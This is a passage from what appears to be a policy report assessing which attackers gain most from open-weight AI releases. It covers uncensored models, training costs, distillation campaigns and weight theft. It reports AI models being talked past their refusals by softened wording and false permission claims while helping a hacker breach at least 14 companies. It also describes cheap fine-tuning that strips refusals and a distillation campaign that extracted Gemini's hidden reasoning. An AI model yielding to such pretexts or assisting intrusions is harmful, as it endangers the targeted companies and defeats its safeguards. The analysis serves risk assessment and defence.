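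These figures compare the models' capabilities, so they overstate what an attacker gives up by choosing K3. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' external safeguards for the tests, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. An attacker must therefore choose between a stronger model that may refuse or report them and a weaker one that will probably comply.

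Open models have improved since then. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 substantially more training after its initial training, according to the company's Kimi technical blog. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on realistic programming tasks using a command line, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. Programming and hacking ability overlap a good deal, though they are not the same, so K3's July results probably understate the abilities of the models attackers could download by November.

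The gap is also a few months on measures of general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on an index that combines many tests. A closed model had matched K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. For Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, the lag was 175 days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete.

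The lag shrinks when a strong open model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Raschka also notes that companies may reach the same scores earlier with private models. Those models matter only to attackers who can get access to them, such as a state that could steal one.

### The supply of uncensored models

Removing a small model's refusals takes only some programming experience and one good computer, because public tools automate much of the work. The largest models also require several servers and someone who can operate them. Most attackers can avoid all this by downloading a copy whose refusals have already been removed.

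In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched Hugging Face to find out how many uncensored models exist. The site hosted 700,000 language models by June 2024. Installing each one takes at least ten minutes, so installing them all in turn would have taken more than 13 years. The researchers instead used the models' published descriptions, which often name the older model and the training data that a new model comes from. A model fine-tuned on toxic text, for example, is probably uncensored even if its description does not say so.

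The team gathered 17,104 likely candidates, mainly by searching for words like "uncensored" and the names of popular models. It then mapped how these models and 1,309 datasets derived from one another. Starting with hand-labelled models and datasets, a machine-learning program used the map to classify the rest. It identified 11,598 uncensored models as of July 2025. The team tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored.

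Uncensored models answered most harmful requests, but not all. The team put 55 such requests to each model in its sample. Uncensored models responded without refusing 69% of the time, compared with 23% for models with safeguards. For requests about malware, the figures were 89% and 30%.

The total of 11,598 overstates the variety of models available. About three-quarters of them (8,647) were compressed copies, nearly all made from other uncensored models. That leaves about 3,000. The copies still matter for access because compression lets a model fit on a home computer.

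The download figures are even easier to misread, because they are a poor measure of how many people wanted a model that would help them do harm. The models were downloaded about 179 million times, an average of 15,461 each, but the ten most popular accounted for nearly half of the total. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had almost 20 million downloads. Its developer released it without safeguards, so there are none to remove, and researchers and companies use models like it as a starting point for their own work.

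Lin and colleagues also examined 188 websites that seemed to offer uncensored AI and confirmed that 52 ran on uncensored open models. Sexual role-play was the most common service, on 37 of the sites, while ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. The study counts all of the role-play as malicious. Some of it involved child abuse, but much of the rest may be legal. Most of the 52 sites also offered models with safeguards. One role-play service with more than 14,000 active users charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month, and its more expensive plans included OpenAI's closed GPT-4o.

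The team found less evidence on three underground forums, where 32 of the 16,106 listings it examined involved uncensored models. About 20 of these advertised ready-made services, and in the others experienced users explained how to set up a model at home. The team also found 229 programs that used uncensored models on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but judged only 14 to have a malicious purpose.

Later counts show that the supply remains large, but not how fast it is growing. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. In September Guézennec found 8,159 with "abliterated", a common term for such models, in their names. Both figures are lower than the 11,598 from 2025, but they include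 only models whose tags or names disclose the change, while Lin and colleagues also inferred which unlabelled models had been changed.

Hugging Face does not screen models before people publish them and generally acts only when users complain. In November, Stokel-Walker reported that it had removed one model whose maker had marketed it for cyberattacks, but thousands of other uncensored models were still available. About a third of the uncensored models in the 2025 study had also spread to at least one of five other hosting sites.

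## Who could train, copy or steal an equivalent model

Some organisations would soon have a model as good as a new open-weight release even if its developer had kept the weights private. They could train one, copy a stronger model's abilities by training on its answers, or steal one. A release saves them time and money but gives them little they could not have obtained anyway. The number of attackers in this group depends mainly on how much such a model costs and how fast that cost falls.

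### A method for counting

An analyst can work out how many organisations could train an equivalent model by estimating the current cost of reaching a given capability, adjusting for the yearly fall in that cost, and then counting those with enough money, chips and skilled staff.

Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year. Matching it would cost about $167 million after one year, $56 million after two and $18.5 million after three. On RAND's scale, only an OC5 operation could pay the original price. An OC4 operation, with a budget of $10 million, could not afford to match the model until after the fourth year.

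In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe how investment becomes performance with the formula p = f_a(f_h(i)). An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) calculations, which the training method f_a turns into performance p. As chips and training methods improve, a fixed level of performance gets cheaper to reach, which they call the access effect, and a fixed budget buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. A large company therefore reaches a new capability first, followed by a mid-sized company and finally an individual, by which time the large company has more advanced capabilities.

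Leading companies also keep raising their budgets. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, reports in *Trends in AI* that the cost of frontier training runs is growing 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a company that spent $500 million on the model in the example would spend $21 billion on its successor three years later. By then, far more organisations could match the old model, but not necessarily the new one.

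### What a training run costs

Researchers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The largest training runs have probably used more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives a method for converting such figures into dollars, which divides the FLOP by the number one chip performs in an hour and multiplies the result by the hourly price of a chip.

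The Nvidia chip in their calculation can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. They assume that the main part of training achieves 15% to 35% of this and that a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% and $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs $22 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $225 million, or from $120 million to $560 million at the extremes of their assumptions.

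The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about $500 million of it on the final runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models, among other things. The table compares OpenAI with two Chinese companies that publish open-weight models.

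| Company | Period | Research and development computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 10% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 23% |
| Z.AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12% |

An organisation that had to work out for itself how to train the model would therefore pay several times the cost of the final run. In the example, where the final run costs $18.5 million, computing would cost about $82 million at MiniMax's ratio and $193 million at OpenAI's. Staff would add to this, and Epoch AI earlier estimated that they accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

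A company that follows the leaders can skip some experiments because it already knows which ideas worked. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation but Z.AI's does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to tell whether it is right. Still, the two Chinese companies are a better guide to the cost of an open-weight model than OpenAI is. Their spending suggests that a competitor needs well over $100 million a year for computing alone, which few criminal groups could raise.

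### How fast the cost falls

Cheaper chips account for a small part of the fall in training costs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Better training methods and data account for more, but researchers disagree widely about how much.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study in which the computation needed for a given performance fell twofold to sixfold a year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a figure of about threefold. A researcher at Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold and an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 60-fold. It looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation, so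 it measures how little computation followers need to catch up.

The table combines four of these rates with the improvement in chips and applies them to the $500 million model.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3-fold | $168 million | $56 million | $19 million |
| 3-fold | 4.5-fold | $112 million | $25 million | $5.6 million |
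| 10-fold | 15-fold | $34 million | $2.3 million | $150,000 |
| 50-fold | 75-fold | $6.7 million | $90,000 | $1,200 |

After three years, the model could be too expensive for a standard operation by a leading state or cheap enough for an amateur, depending on how fast the cost falls. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on government control of advanced AI, warns that if progress continues, a single consumer graphics card might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model.

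Past examples are near the top of the table. Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or almost fourfold a year. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, a fall of about threefold a year.

The faster rates are also less certain. The Epoch AI researcher notes that few developers disclose how much computation they use, so some estimates are based on only a few models. One method occasionally produces absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. Another assumes that all companies have equally good training methods at any given time, and correcting this might make the rate up to nine times slower. However, none of the estimates fully captures improvements in the later stages of training, where companies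 have recently made much of their progress.

A small organisation may also benefit less from the fall than a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that much of the measured progress came from a few innovations that help more as training runs grow. In its experiments, a modern model design needed 6.3 times less computation than an older one in a run of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The projected saving at 10^23 FLOP exceeds 20,000-fold, but that projection goes five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so the exact figure is unreliable. Still, if the pattern holds, someone trying to match a model with a very small run would lose part of the saving that the table assumes.

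These disagreements matter less for the first months after a release. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking. Over six months, the cost of matching a $500 million model falls to $290 million at the slowest rate in the table and $130 million at the tenfold rate. At either rate, a release comes long before most attackers could train an equivalent. The yearly rate mainly affects how long they would have had to wait without the release.

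### How many organisations could train one

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Twelve organisations made them: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection, Nvidia, Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Z.AI. OpenAI and Google together made 14 of the 33. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models took as much compute.

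More recent figures are forecasts. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, project how much computing power the world will use for training and divide it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from investment in the largest training run and the number of notable models each year. The two papers' central forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP are similar in the near term.

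| Forecast | Around the end of 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 24 (90% interval 12–38) | 81 by the end of 2028 (45–148) |
| Epoch AI | About 30 (10–80 across scenarios) | Over 200 by the start of 2030 |

Both forecasts count models, not the organisations that could make them. The 2025 list had almost three models per organisation. If that ratio still held, the forecasts would imply about 9 to 11 organisations with models above 10^26 FLOP now and around 30 by the end of 2028. This conversion is rough because a few established companies could account for most of the growth in the number of models.

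Kumar and Manning also forecast how many new models each year will use at least a tenth as much training compute as the largest run so far. Their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 a year through 2028. The number of models above a fixed compute threshold can therefore grow quickly without the leading group getting much bigger, which is broadly consistent with Pilz and colleagues' argument.

These counts leave out organisations that could train a large model but have not done so. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the AI laboratories of Google and Meta used roughly another 15%. More than half was therefore elsewhere, including in cloud services that organisations can rent.

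A large training run also doesn't need the largest data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the capacity of roughly 105,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of that of the biggest known site. Running at 25% of peak speed, it could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about six weeks. Export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, but Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia.

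Money and chips are still not enough to train an equivalent model. Pilz and colleagues point out that training on thousands of chips is a difficult engineering problem, and that leading companies now publish little about how they do it. Even a run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 5,200 chips for three months. A criminal group with $22 million would have to rent such a cluster without attracting attention and hire people who can manage it. So probably far fewer attackers could train an equivalent than could afford the chips, and most of those able to train one are likely to be states or to have a state's support.

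### Where computing power is a poor guide to capability

Epoch AI's 2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP includes one from the oil company Aramco but none from DeepSeek. Counting only the organisations on that list would have missed one of the most important open-weight developers. DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months, while using less training computation.

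Many companies do not publish how much computation they used to train their models, so Epoch AI estimates it from the models' test scores. When Epoch AI checked this method against models with known figures, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. These estimates partly reflect capability already, so they can't show how closely computation and capability are related.

Specialised models make the threshold even less useful. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed, according to Pilz and colleagues. That much computation would cost around $225 at the chip prices above. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon, and the main obstacles to building such a tool are data and scientific expertise. An attacker who could not train a general model might therefore still be able to train a specialised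 one.

### Copying a stronger model's abilities

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can avoid much of this expense. AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The Epoch AI researcher gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the abilities of the original BERT for 3% of the training computation. Customers of a closed model can also distill it by sending it many questions and training their own model on the answers, though most developers forbid this.

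Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes one such campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. Google's Gemini models normally show users only a summary of their reasoning. The prompts told Gemini to write its reasoning in the user's language, apparently to obtain the full reasoning and reproduce Gemini's abilities in languages other than English. Google says it spotted the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It traced such attempts to companies and researchers around the world, and saw no direct attacks on its frontier models by the state hacking groups it tracks.

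Later cases were much larger. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. The overall average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily match.

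In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), alleges that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models. It says they spread their requests across cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and switched routes when a provider blocked them. Blocking direct requests may not be enough. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that companies can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop.

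At an illustrative $45 per million output tokens, ten billion tokens of answers would cost $450,000, which is within the budget of a crime syndicate at OC3. But the buyer also needs a capable model to train on the answers, computing power, and enough skill to choose good questions and discard bad answers. A small group is therefore more likely to copy one skill than a whole frontier model. The known large campaigns came from companies that already had the model, computing power and skill.

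How much these companies gained is unclear. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and say it considerably shortened development and reduced its cost. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much China's AI sector depends on distillation. The number of exchanges shows how hard the companies tried, but not how much worse their models would have been without distillation.

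For most attackers, the indirect effect of distillation matters more. Several of the accused companies publish their weights, so someone who could never run a distillation campaign can download a model that may have benefited from one. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query, so it gives no direct access to the stronger models that companies keep for internal use.

### Stealing the weights or the know-how

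A thief gets the finished model without paying to train it. RAND notes that the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how the weights fit together), which may be possible to infer from the weights.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, security companies and AI developers, and drew on their judgement to estimate how feasible each method of theft was for each of the five tiers. The scores are rough averages, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. Success also depends on the company's defences, so the scores don't give a single probability of theft for each tier. RAND therefore paired the tiers with five levels of security.

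Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same approach to research know-how. Levels 1 and 2 are largely ordinary good practice. Level 3 gives meaningful protection against insiders and organised criminals (OC3), and a company can probably reach it without changing much about how it works. Protection against state operations (OC4 and OC5) could require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and possibly government help. Applied to model weights, this suggests that crime syndicates could realistically steal them only from a company with weak defences, while leading states threaten nearly every company.

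Weights can still leak through carelessness. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time: Meta's first Llama model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Meta and Mistral had already shared these models with selected outsiders. Once copies circulate, attackers who had no part in the leak can use them as they would an official release.

Know-how is easier to steal than weights because people can reveal it in conversation. Participants in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study thought that attackers at all five tiers could exploit human weaknesses, such as employees who talk too freely at conferences. But an amateur who overheard a training secret would have no chips to use it on, whereas a well-funded competitor could use it to skip some of the experiments that make up most of its computing costs.

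Google DeepMind expects a model's help with weapons to matter most to people with low to medium resources, and it thinks they are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of stealing the model's weights. If so, better security at AI companies mainly keeps models from capable states and syndicates, while publishing weights makes far more difference to attackers with fewer resources.

### Models built on earlier open weights

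Many models that look independent were built from weights that someone else published. DeepSeek, for example, made smaller versions of its R1 model by further training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. The developer of such a model may never have paid for a large training run and may not be able to do one.

Epoch AI's forecast partly avoids this problem by counting training runs instead of finished products. It treats DeepSeek's R1 and V3 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. This rule gives a better estimate of who can train a model from scratch, but it leaves out organisations that could make an existing open model much more capable.

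Whether to count those organisations depends on whether the baseline includes earlier open-weight releases. A group that could bring last year's model up to the new standard for $1 million gains little from the new release, even though it could never have afforded the original training. But it has that option only because of an earlier release, so it may have gained a great deal from open-weight releases as a whole.

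The number of organisations that could train an equivalent model from scratch should be reported separately from the number that could build one from weights that are already public. A combined count will make each new release look less important as more open models accumulate. Organisations starting from public weights would need to pay only for closing the gap between the best existing open model and the new one. If the new model is only slightly better, many groups may be able to afford that. After a large jump, it could cost almost as much as a new training run.

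## Do attackers with moderate resources gain most?

A common argument holds that a strong open-weight release most helps attackers with moderate resources, who have enough skill, staff and money to use the model but could not have built it, such as criminal organisations and states without access to the best chips. The reasoning is that the weakest attackers cannot make good use of a very large model, and the strongest already have something as good or better.

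Cheap hosted copies of large models have already weakened the premise about the weakest attackers.

### Who argues what

The argument is clearest in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, predicts that lone actors will gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while their lack of expertise and the physical work will still hold them back. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can turn the same information into a working capability. States gain less relative to what they can already do, but the review adds that a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms to a state with specialists, its own data and automated laboratories.

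Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most misuse of the largest open models. That claim is about who can use such a model, and it leaves open who gains most from the release, because an attacker with a developer's resources might have trained a similar model anyway.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, has stressed different attackers in different publications. Its *Beyond the Binary* warns that open releases can make misuse easier for well-resourced actors, while its *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that they could help "even moderately skilled actors". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expresses most concern about highly motivated attackers, since many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards. These publications describe attackers by money, skill and motivation, which are different things. "Well-resourced"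 is also relative, since a ransomware group with forty staff has far more resources than a teenager but far fewer than a state.

Others expect the least skilled attackers to gain most. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, tested how much AI-written code helps "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who rely on other people's tools. The paper describes this group as having the most to gain from AI-assisted coding, but that was the reason for the study, not a result.

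In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre forecast the gains from AI separately for five hacking tasks and three groups of attackers. It did not expect the middle group alone to gain most in any of the tasks. It expected novices to gain most in phishing and in researching targets, starting from a low base. For moving through a network after a break-in, it expected no gain for novices and a minimal gain for the other two groups. For stealing data, it expected all three groups to gain equally. The forecast covered all AI, looked only two years ahead and predates today's agents, but it shows that the group that gains most can differ between stages of the same attack.

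### Calculating the gain

An attacker usually has several routes to the same goal, such as using a closed model, running an older open one, hiring a specialist or working without AI. If V is the value of the best available route, the attacker's gain from a release is:

Gain = V(after) − V(before)

The value of each route depends on what the attacker could achieve with it, the chance that something stops them, and the cost. A simple version is:

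V = C × (1 − p) − k

C is what this attacker could achieve if nothing interfered, on a scale from 0 to 100. It depends on the attacker's skill as well as the model's capability, so it can differ between attackers using the same model. The chance that a refusal, a ban or detection stops the attacker is p, and k is the cost in points on the same scale.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) takes a similar approach. It defines the help an AI assistant gives as a difference in risk, and takes into account the time users lose getting around safeguards. A user might spend more time on jailbreaks than the assistant saves, in which case their best option before the release would be to work without it.

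A release adds routes without removing any, so by this measure an attacker's gain cannot be negative. A release can also improve an existing route. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which would lower p for the closed model.

The table applies the formula to four hypothetical attackers, using invented numbers to show how the calculation works. In this example, no earlier open model is good enough to be any attacker's best route.

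| Attacker | Route | C | p | k | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Closed chatbot | 30 | 40% | 3 | 15 |
| Novice | Small open model at home | 20 | 10% | 1 | 17 |
| Criminal team | Closed model through false accounts | 75 | 40% | 5 | 40 |
| Criminal team | Large open model on rented machines | 70 | 10% | 8 | 55 |
| Sanctioned state | Closed model through resellers | 90 | 30% | 13 | 50 |
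| Sanctioned state | Large open model on its own machines | 80 | 10% | 10 | 62 |
| Frontier state | Its own private model | 100 | 10% | 0 | 90 |
| Frontier state | Large open model on its own machines | 90 | 10% | 1 | 80 |

The novice gains 2 points, the criminal team 15 and the sanctioned state 12. The frontier state gains nothing because it keeps using its own model, which is still worth 90. The attackers with moderate resources therefore gain most, which is consistent with the argument. For the criminal team and the sanctioned state, the open model is less capable than the closed one, but they gain because it is much less likely to refuse their requests or expose them.

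### When the peak moves

Each row of the next table changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Novice's gain | Criminal team's gain | Sanctioned state's gain | Frontier state's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| The closed model stops the criminal team 20% of the time instead of 40% | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| The open model costs the sanctioned state 6 points instead of 10 | 2 | 15 | 16 | 0 |
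| The novice's C with a small open model rises from 20 to 30 | 11 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Closed models stop every outside customer 20 percentage points more often | 8 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Using its own model costs the frontier state 30 points instead of 0 | 2 | 15 | 12 | 20 |

The criminal team's lead over the sanctioned state could easily be reversed. A saving of 4 points on hardware would put the state ahead, and a more reliable supply of accounts for closed models would eliminate the team's gain.

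The black-market supply of access to closed models is growing. iFeng's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report, describes criminals selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for up to 97% less than the normal price. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider bans the account. States have a similar option. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers that illegally sells access to leading American models in China. The better these markets work, the less attackers with moderate resources gain from open weights.

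Attackers with moderate resources can also be too good at a task to gain much from AI. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts considered how much AI would help crime syndicates at RAND's OC3 level get into a network. The baseline was a 60% chance of success without the extra help, so AI could add at most 40 percentage points, compared with 90 for an attacker starting at 10%. The experts saw real benefits in debugging attack code and adapting published flaws to new targets, but many considered the high baseline a major constraint. Crime syndicates are already strong at routine tasks like this, so they are more likely to gain most on harder tasks, where they often fail.

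### Passing a model down to weaker users

The first premise assumes that attackers have to run and modify the model themselves. But as Tse and colleagues warn, a skilled team can do this work for everyone else. Their claim about well-resourced actors therefore applies only to doing the difficult work, since other attackers can use the result.

A team that removes a model's refusals pays for the work only once. *Guardrails Under Test* (CTC at West Point, 2026) cites a case in which less than $200 of fine-tuning on one graphics card cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1%. If 1,000 people download such a model, the work costs less than 20 cents per user. Larger models are harder to change, and removing their refusals can make them less capable, but researchers have already removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

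Someone who downloads a large model still has to find hardware to run it, whereas a hosted copy provides both the model and the hardware. The article therefore calls a model's size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". The barrier disappears for anyone with an account once one operator hosts an uncensored version.

In June 2026, Joshua Saxe, who writes about security, argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that closed models had held attackers back partly because providers log how they are used. Even an attacker who got past a model's refusals risked revealing their methods and targets to investigators. GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model that many users considered good enough for long, independent tasks, and it runs privately on eight accelerators. Saxe expected criminals to start selling access to models like it, along with the software that turns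 them into hacking agents, much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

In the example, suppose the novice rents a hosted uncensored copy of the large open model. Their C rises to 30, the same as with the closed chatbot, while p stays at 10% and the cost is 3 points. This route is worth 24, so the novice's gain rises from 2 to 9. The criminal team still gains more, and if it runs the service, it also earns the fees.

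The criminal services that researchers have examined so far support only part of Saxe's forecast. People clearly want to buy uncensored AI, but they often get something else:

- Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reports that the security company Sophos found a subscription service called Luciferus that could generate malware.
- Kriminal.ai advertised a chatbot with no guardrails, but it was reselling access to Grok, a closed model, according to Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*.
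- A third service was close to a fraud. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) describes how the security company Positive Technologies and researchers at ITMO University examined its leaked source code. They found an ordinary open Mistral model with instructions to pretend to be an AI without limits. It summarised public articles on cybersecurity, and the automatic network scanning and shape-changing viruses in its advertisements did not exist. About 200 of more than 4,000 registered users had paid.

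The best evidence for the forecast is the openly advertised service that already lets novices rent an uncensored GLM-5.3 for $20 a month. Novices are the buyers on criminal forums least able to tell a good service from a bad one, so skilled customers probably get more for the same money.

According to iFeng, some criminal and state-backed groups break into companies' cloud servers and run their own models there, which lets them avoid hardware costs. Breaking in takes hacking skill, so this method helps moderately capable attackers much more than novices.

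### Smaller models

Progress in small models also weakens the first premise, because a capability that needs a server today may later run on a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. Osman (2026) forecast in *The Desktop Frontier* that in roughly 18 months one such card would be able to run a model of GLM-5.2's class. Osman promotes running AI on one's own hardware and so has an interest in optimistic forecasts.

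If these estimates are right, hardware limits delay home users' access to a given capability by a year or two at most. In the example, if a small model becomes as useful to the novice as the closed chatbot, the novice's gain rises from 2 to 11, which is still below the criminal team's 15. To catch up, the novice would have to achieve more with the small model than they now can with the best closed one, and better hardware alone won't make that possible. The delay also makes the capability less useful to attackers, because defenders can use the time to fix the flaws that models with that capability can find.

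### Agents that replace skill

The novice's low C reflects a lack of skill, so the argument would be weaker if AI agents could supply that skill. Two RAND studies suggest that they can now do so for some attacks.

The first study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), set 157 participants hacking challenges and gave half of them access to closed chatbots. On the easiest complete attack, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices improved most on the first questions, which suggests that AI mainly helped them get started. But the differences were generally not statistically significant.

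In the second study, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. It solved each one in under an hour, including those that almost no one in the first study had solved, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a program got stuck.

A real case supports the same conclusion. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker with little apparent skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker gave vague instructions, and the models researched the targets and wrote the attack code. The models objected only ten times in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time the hacker got past the objection by softening the wording and claiming to have permission.

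All three cases, however, involved closed models. These cases show that novices gain a great deal from AI, but not that they gain a great deal from an open-weight release. In the example, suppose agents double the novice's C with every model. The closed chatbot is then worth 33 points and the small open model 35. The novice is about twice as dangerous, but the gain from the release is still 2 points.

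If the novice can also rent the uncensored copy of the large model, that route would be worth 51. This is a gain of 18, compared with 15 for the criminal team if agents do nothing for the team. Novices therefore gain most only if they have both agents and easy access to hosted open models. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same work with Qwen 3.6, an open model small enough to run locally. But closed models did so little to stop that hacker that the main benefits of switching would be privacy and a lower bill.

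Agents also help skilled users. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. This appears to contradict RAND's first study, but competing teams are not ordinary novices, and an agent that needs guidance is more useful to people who can recognise its mistakes. As agents need less guidance, skilled users' advantage should shrink for simple attacks.

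This advantage will last longer where hacking is only part of the job. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of an attack on the Firefox browser that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3. A website could use it to steal visitors' files, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the site. Extortion also requires someone to negotiate with victims and launder the money. An established group already has people for this, so a better model is more useful to it than to a novice who has only the attack code.

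The case that attackers with moderate resources gain most is already weak for simple attacks on poorly protected targets, but it is stronger for attacks that also take organisation, physical work or long experience.

### What the strongest states still gain

The frontier state's gain is zero only if its own model is private, free to use and better than open-weight models. Not every powerful state has such a model, and those that do may not want to use it for everything.

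States that rely on other people's closed models gain the most secrecy by switching to open-weight ones. Saxe points out that anyone using a foreign company's closed model leaves a record with that company. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, by attacksurfaceai, warns that defenders may lose sight of sophisticated attackers as those attackers stop using such services. A state that already runs its own private model gains little extra secrecy from an open one.

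Cost is a better reason for a frontier state to use an open model. CyberScoop reported in August 2026 that XBOW, which builds AI for security testing, had found that cheaper models, including GLM-5.2, performed well on many hacking tasks. Its head of AI said they had become good enough to be worth using at their lower price. A state with thousands of routine operations might use open models for those and reserve its best model for difficult targets. In the example, this becomes worthwhile when using its own model costs more than 10 points. If the cost is 30 points, the frontier state gains more than anyone else.

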